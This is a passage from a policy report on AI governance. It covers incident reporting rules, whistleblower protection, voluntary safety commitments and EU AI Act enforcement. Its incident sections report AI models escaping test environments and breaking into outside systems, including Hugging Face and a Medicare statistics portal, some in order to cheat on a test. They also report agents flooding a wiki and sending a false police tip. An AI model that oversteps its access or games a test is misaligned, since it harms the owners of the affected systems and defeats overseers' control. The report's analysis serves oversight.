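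The company marks every redaction and gives the reason. The authority reads the full text and can order the company to restore a passage. The company pays a fine for each day that a document is late or incomplete. The fine for a knowingly false statement is a share of yearly revenue. If a system card leaves out a test, the company may not accept new customers for that model until it publishes the missing entry.

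The numbering would make omissions easy to find. If a framework listed a test for loss of control as number 12, a system card without an entry 12 would be incomplete at release, and there would be no dispute about what the company had meant to promise. A company could still write "not run" and give a poor excuse, but it would have to do so publicly.

Companies might respond by listing fewer tests. A treaty should therefore fix a minimum list of risks, such as the four in the EU's Code, and require at least one test for each. States could share a public register and number the risks the same way. An official with no technical training can see that an entry is missing, so even countries without AI experts could enforce that part of the duty. They would still need outside evaluators to judge whether the results are right.

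## Reporting serious incidents and protecting staff who speak up

Developers publish safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports on a schedule, but a serious incident, such as a model breaking into someone's computers, can happen at any time. Governments therefore also want developers to report incidents to them promptly. In 2026 some developers took months to report them.

### How a reporting duty works

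A rule that requires incident reporting first has to define an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Their framework also covers who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. These choices depend on what the reporting system is for. A regulator that wants to punish companies needs names and proof, while other developers who want to avoid the same failure mainly need technical detail.

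The reporting deadline usually runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know about. But this gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that spots the problem the same day.

Short deadlines help to limit the damage, but early reports are thin because the company is still looking for the cause. The EU's Code of Practice therefore splits the report into stages, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. The deadline for the first report depends on what the model helped to cause:

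- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an attack can still be spreading when the company discovers it.

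The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The public does not see the incident reports filed in California or the EU. California exempts its reports from the state's Public Records Act, though from January 2027 the emergency office must send legislators and the governor an anonymised annual summary. EU reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

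When one developer has a serious incident, others may never hear what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that collecting reports lets people find root causes and share the lessons. It cites a method from aviation for identifying the conditions that made a pilot's error likely. For an AI agent that breaks into a website, those conditions might include an internet connection it did not need and logs that nobody read.

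### The incidents of 2026

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the live systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the break-in that month. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

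Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins during tests.

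Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked it as spam, which probably limited the harm to some wasted time. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

In May, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report by 7 September, a Commission spokesman said in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident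 known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

### The Medicare case, day by day

The best-documented case is in Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them in chronological order. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

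OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

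The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell Australia. The table shows how the two reporting rules apply to those dates.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to report? | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No, on the known facts |
| When did the clock start? | When OpenAI became aware of its model's involvement, by 12 August | It did not start |
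| What was the deadline? | 17 August at the latest | None. A qualifying incident discovered on 12 August would have been due by 27 August |
| Who would have received the report? | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities in the EU | Nobody. A qualifying report would have gone to California's emergency office |
| Did OpenAI have to tell Australia? | No | No |

The EU answer is only "probably" because the Code sets no threshold for when a breach counts as serious. The agent ran commands on a government server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file, which many people would call a cyberattack. But the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act's definition overrides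 the Code's where they conflict, so OpenAI could argue that reading health statistics and file names caused none of these. It could also argue that the act doesn't cover models under test, though lawyers dispute this, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

A company could have met every deadline without telling Australia, because both rules require reports to the developer's regulators and neither requires a warning to the victim. European data protection law is better here, because an organisation must normally tell the people affected by a personal data breach if the risk to them is high. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 17 August, the agency could have started fixing the vulnerability 24 days earlier.

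### Why near misses go unreported

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model carried out a cyberattack that cost hospitals $900 million but injured nobody, the attack would probably not qualify, because the damage would fall below the law's $1 billion threshold.

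The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Reporting this could reveal a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. But the definition leaves out an agent that openly breaks into a stranger's server, because it has not deceived its developer. The developer also initially judges whether the risk has materially increased.

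The Code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they assess their own models, and their report on a serious incident must include any related near misses they detect. They have no deadline for reporting a near miss that is unrelated to a serious incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

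These gaps matter because near misses often have the same causes as disasters. The Medicare agent found statistics that Australia's deputy prime minister called "not particularly sensitive". An agent that behaved the same way, with as little supervision, could have found patient records on a different server. A definition based on harm would treat the two cases differently, even though the developer would have made the same mistake in both.

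A definition based on what the model did would cover both. OpenAI took this approach in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September with reports on six cases from the previous six months. According to ABC News, the framework applies to models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. These categories are closer to a list of near misses than anything in SB 53, and they would cover the German wiki, which fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change the categories.

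### What protects employees

Employees often know about an incident well before anyone outside the company. Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had wanted to warn Australia in mid-August.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

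Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

Little of this would have helped the employee who wanted to warn Australia. A break-in at a statistics portal is not a catastrophic risk, OpenAI had apparently not broken SB 53, and foreign governments are not on the list of recipients. A confidentiality agreement could still have stopped her. She might have been safer reporting a suspected crime to an American agency, because an older Californian law protects employees who report violations of law to the government. That law also helps staff SB 53 does not cover, such as a product manager who sees the logs. But a dangerous act by a model is not necessarily illegal, and neither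 law gives her a general right to go to a journalist.

The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on a model. The employee could have used the confidential tool from California, but she might have struggled to enforce European protection against dismissal there. The Code mentions retaliation only in a list of example signs of a "healthy risk culture", which also includes anonymous staff surveys. The list ends in "and/or", so a signatory could claim to have a healthy culture by pointing only to the other signs.

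In the Paris Declaration, published on Government.nl, governments promise channels for "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include contractors, to raise concerns. But the promise covers only concerns about "systemic risks", and the United States has not made it.

### The case against a wide duty

A wide definition of a reportable incident could produce so many reports that a serious warning sits unread among trivial ones. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice a single email. If one agent run in a million produced a near miss, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. At one working day per report, reviewing them would occupy the AI Office's whole 36-person evaluation unit for more than five weeks.

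Regulators can manage a large volume of reports by sorting them. A developer could report break-ins individually and list minor events once a month, grouped by cause. The Code already allows signatories to combine similar incidents from the same reporting period. Ziosi and colleagues want California to decide how it will triage incident information and to make sure that companies report enough of it. A lower reporting threshold brings in more information but makes triage harder.

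Lawyers for AI companies will worry that a frank report could be used against their clients. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 American states demanded that evidence be kept, and Australia's inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could be charged with a crime. A company that expects prosecution has a reason to write as little as possible, and perhaps to avoid investigating too closely.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to data breach notices under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, since a prosecutor can still use the facts in a report. A law could go further by barring authorities from using a report filed promptly as evidence of fault, while letting them prove the same facts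 from logs and witnesses. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

Staying silent about an incident can also bring a developer criticism. Albanese complained about the break-in and about how long OpenAI had taken to notify the government and how it had done so.

One security objection is that attackers could learn from the reports. A description of how the agent got into the Medicare portal would have helped criminals until Services Australia fixed the hole. This is a good reason to delay publication and leave out technical steps, but the system's owner needs those steps immediately. OpenAI shared the Medicare vulnerability with the Australian government, which closed the portal and moved the data.

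### An incident duty that can be checked

This draft defines incidents mainly by what a model does. The figures are only examples.

1. The duty applies to any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the national authority has designated because of its capabilities. It covers testing, training and internal use as well as released models.
2. The company reports an incident if its model enters or changes an outside computer system without permission, escapes a test environment, disables or deceives the company's monitoring, or contributes to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in damage. An event that would have met this definition if a person, a safeguard or luck had not prevented it is a near miss.
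3. The clock starts when anyone working for the company sees evidence that an incident has probably happened. The company checks the logs of every agent run with internet access within 14 days of the run.
4. The company warns the owner of any affected system within 24 hours and its national authority within 72 hours. It sends the authority a root cause analysis within 60 days, and a list of near misses every month. The authority alerts its counterpart in the victim's country within 24 hours of receiving the first report.
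5. The company keeps the logs for five years, with a dated record of who first noticed each incident. Every quarter the authority picks 200 agent runs at random and looks for incidents that the company missed.
6. The authority publishes an account of each incident within 90 days, without trade secrets or details of holes that remain open.
7. The company pays a fine for each day that a warning or report is late, and a larger one if it hid the incident. Nobody may use a report made on time as an admission of fault.
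8. No contract may stop current or former staff, including contractors, from telling the authority of any participating state about an incident or near miss. A company that punishes someone for doing so pays compensation and a fine.

Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to check the Medicare agent's logs by 3 July. If the check had found the break-in that day, Services Australia would have had a warning by 4 July, 68 days before the email arrived.

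The 14-day check is the most expensive part. A company with billions of runs would have to rely on software to flag suspicious ones, and the software would miss some. The rule covers only agents with internet access, so a company that can't keep up with the checks could give fewer agents that access.

The random sample would rarely catch a single hidden incident among billions of runs, but it could show whether the company had kept its logs and checked them on time. Employees are more likely than the sample to expose a deliberate cover-up, so the eighth clause lets them report to any participating state. Each of those states would need a contact point staffed day and night, so that warnings do not wait in a public mailbox.

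## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

Most safety promises developers have made since 2023 are voluntary, such as OpenAI's framework for reporting incidents. Companies still keep some of them, including some that cost them money.

### Why a company would keep its word

A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the developer with the better record, and its lawyers may copy the developer's public promises into the contract. Staff also have leverage, because few people can train a frontier model and those who care about safety can leave for a rival. A promise can also help a company's managers get safeguards built. Anthropic (2026) says that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, made safeguards a condition of launching new models, which pushed the fast-growing company to build them sooner. These safeguards included filters that block help with chemical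 and biological weapons.

Companies may also hope that keeping their promises will persuade legislators not to regulate them. That motive has weakened in the United States. On the day of the White House's AI accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The EU and several American states have been more willing to regulate.

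Competition works against all of these motives. Suppose developers A and B share a market worth $100 million a year equally, and a safety test costs $5 million. A developer that skips the test launches earlier and takes $20 million in sales from a rival that runs it. Each skipped test also costs each company an average of $10 million, because accidents make customers lose trust in the whole industry. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of dollars.

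| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A skips the test** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

If B tests, A earns 60 by skipping and 45 by testing. If B skips, A earns 30 by skipping and 15 by testing. A earns more by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both skip and earn 30 each. They would have earned 45 each if both had tested.

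In this example, a company always gains $15 million by skipping the test. Losing customers or staff could cost it more than that, but only if people find out. If outsiders discover one skipped test in three, skipping loses money on average only when each discovery costs the company more than $45 million. Evidence that outsiders can check makes discovery more likely, so it helps companies keep their promises and helps outsiders judge whether they have.

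Companies have more reason to run safety tests than the table suggests, because they compete for years and a developer that skips a test now can expect its rivals to do the same later. But with six or more companies in the race, cooperation is also harder than the table suggests, since each company has to trust all the others.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough check on AI companies' promises is Wang and colleagues' study of eight commitments the companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

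The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
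| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find faults | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
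| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Most companies scored zero |

The study gives the last figure as 17% in its summary but 23% in its detailed results, because Palantir, a data analysis company, scores zero in one and 100% in the other. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way.

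Companies did much worse on promises that cost money or could embarrass them than on describing what their models can do, as one would expect from the payoff table. But a low score on protecting model weights is weak evidence of poor security, because even a company with good defences may withhold details that could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this but note that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

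The scores can also be too generous. Where a promise was vague, the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The study can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups of signatories had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the companies would have done much of what earned them the 53% overall average even without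 the commitments.

Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, commitments tailored to each company or type of company, and results that the public can verify. The White House had already tailored some of its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, giving Meta and Microsoft different tasks. To allow verification, the researchers suggest a report six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept them, but critics can use it to decide what to check.

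### What became of the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and the deadline makes the promise easy to check. In early 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counted twelve companies with such frameworks. Even if all twelve had signed at Seoul, at least four of the sixteen signatories had no framework a year after the deadline.

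Not all twelve companies acted because of the Seoul commitments, either. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, before the summit. At most nine companies might therefore have acted because of Seoul, and some of them may have been copying competitors or preparing for the EU's rules.

The companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. It is much harder to tell whether they have kept this promise, because a company that withholds a model need not tell anyone. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next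 day that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. Such decisions are costly, and they are evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. But they came after a summer of break-ins by OpenAI's models, so the public reaction may have had more influence than the 2024 pledge.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The text runs to fewer than 400 words. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

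- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed

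The reports go no higher than the board, which has no government supervisor above it as a bank's board does. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reporting.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for non-compliance. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, but added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing. Elon Musk of xAI, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and a legislator could cite that text in proposing binding rules.

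The companies had considerable influence over that text. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Still, the soft wording brought in Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later.

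In October the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord. The table lists these dates, taken from Stan's report of the White House statement.

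| Date | Promise | What an outsider could ask for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the person in charge | The team's size and whether it can stop a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | The announcement | How soon the controls must work |
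| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | How strict they are, since each company can set its own |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The date of the meeting | What the committee finds, and what follows |

People can see some failures because the commitments have deadlines. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that cannot name one has missed the deadline.

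The dates do much less to ensure good audits. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor and agree on access, so a company may pick a firm it already uses or one that asks for little. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given evaluators access during the autumn, so the deadline may require nothing new from them. It isn't clear that METR would count as a "hired" auditor, because it takes no payment from AI companies. The last promise is the weakest because, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company could miss the January meeting without breaking its word.

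The accord also departs from the advice to tailor commitments to each company. Nvidia, which mostly makes chips but also trains models, made the same promises as OpenAI. A useful commitment from Nvidia might have been, for example, to tell the government which customers are assembling enough chips to train a frontier model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic's original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause on its own.

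Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge was competition. The company wrote that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is the top right cell of the payoff table, where A tests, B skips testing, and A falls behind. Anthropic also argued that if it fell behind, it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

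Anthropic gave other reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a danger level, but its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have come out. Some of the safeguards it would have needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites the research organisation RAND as saying that protecting model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US federal government mostly had not.

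According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two lists, one of what it will do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong protection against theft by governments moved to the second list. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish risk reports every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

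Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has done some of this by supporting SB 53 and proposing a lower computation threshold.

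On reflection, Williams and Freund think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They also point out that the promise was never as firm as it looked, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Some of the anger comes from Anthropic having let people believe that the commitment was binding.

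Anthropic's reasoning about competition is sound within its limits, but the timing shows how little a voluntary promise can be relied on. The company says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it removed the commitment before it could constrain the company much. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the February wording, a company that reaches this threshold has to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. The old policy would have required Anthropic, at an earlier stage of automation, to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the February policy three times.

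The new policy does contain a more promising kind of commitment. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Promises of the form "we will if you will" avoid the worst outcome in the payoff table, in which one company bears the cost alone. But they depend on each company being able to see what the others are doing, and so far companies mostly rely on what the others choose to publish.

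A company could promise to give 90 days' notice before weakening a safety commitment, and to keep the old rule for any model already in training. This would still let it change its mind, but would stop it from dropping a safeguard because a particular model was about to fail it.

### When a broken promise is deception

American law can apply to promises that companies make voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

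A regulator's order can turn one company's voluntary privacy promises into a binding duty. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and accepted an order that required it to keep them. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

How well the FTC can enforce AI safety commitments depends on their wording. If a developer advertises that it tests every model before release but has skipped one, the statement is false. If it promises to hire an auditor by 31 December and fails, the FTC's case would be stronger had the company never intended to hire one, or gone on telling customers that it had. If a company says only that it "aims to" hold a board meeting, there is almost nothing the FTC could prove false. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital may well care whether anyone outside the company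 checks a model, but few people consider a company's board committees when choosing a chatbot.

Like SB 53, the rule against deception gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It also doesn't stop a company from changing a policy openly, as Anthropic did in February, though customers who had already paid might complain about what they were told when they signed up.

Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI. Even so, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation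 has not yet established that either company deceived anyone.

The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He therefore helps both to negotiate the companies' promises and to punish deceptive ones. This could make the accord somewhat easier to enforce than its text alone does, or it could make the agency reluctant to embarrass companies that the White House is praising.

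### When companies promise together

Competition law can make it hard for both developers to agree to test, which is the obvious solution to the payoff table. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed to delay a better engine, customers would wait longer for it and neither company would lose sales to the other. A court could see an agreement to delay a better AI model in much the same way, even if the companies' motive was safety.

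On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The subscribers will have to prove the agreement, and courts normally want more evidence than similar behaviour, because executives can express the same opinion without having agreed on anything. Records of private meetings could provide such evidence.

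Eleven days later all four companies signed the White House accord and promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Agreeing on how to test a model for biological risks is probably legally safe, because each company still decides when to release its products. A common limit on how capable the next models may be, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November, would do more to stop a race but carries much more legal risk.

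Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use an exemption to discuss prices or keep out new competitors. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and warnings about incidents, but few companies would risk a joint pause on guidance alone. A law requiring every developer to test would avoid the problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with their rivals.

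## Binding law and how it is enforced

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation, unless it has deceived its customers. If it breaks a law, an authority can fine it or take its model off the market, but only if the authority notices and can prove the breach. The EU's AI Act provides the strongest powers of this kind over general-purpose models, and the European Commission has held them since 2 August 2026.

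### From complaint to fine

A firm that builds on another company's general-purpose AI model may complain to the European Commission if it suspects that the developer skipped the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm must give its name and its reasons, preferably with documents. Members of the public, such as patients or novelists, have no equivalent channel, because the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

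The AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative or at a national authority's request, according to the act's preamble as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk.

The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, the request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

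If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself under *Article 92* (European Commission). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. METR's team inside Anthropic cannot demand this. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. That could complicate hiring METR, which has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

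If the evaluation shows, for example, that the model can help criminals break into hospital networks, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93* text. It can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying document alone isn't enough for it to order safeguards. The developer can instead offer its own measures, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

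The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds documents, refuses access or ignores an order.

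The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each formal step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

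### What signing the Code changes

The AI Act's duties apply even to a developer that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. Meta therefore has to justify its own methods, and xAI has to do so for the two chapters it did not sign. The Commission warns in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

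A signatory that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the law. If it reports a serious cybersecurity breach after 20 days, when the Code allows five, the Commission cannot fine it just for missing the Code's deadline. The Commission would have to show a breach of Article 55, which requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The company would then have to explain why 20 days was not an undue delay when it had agreed to five.

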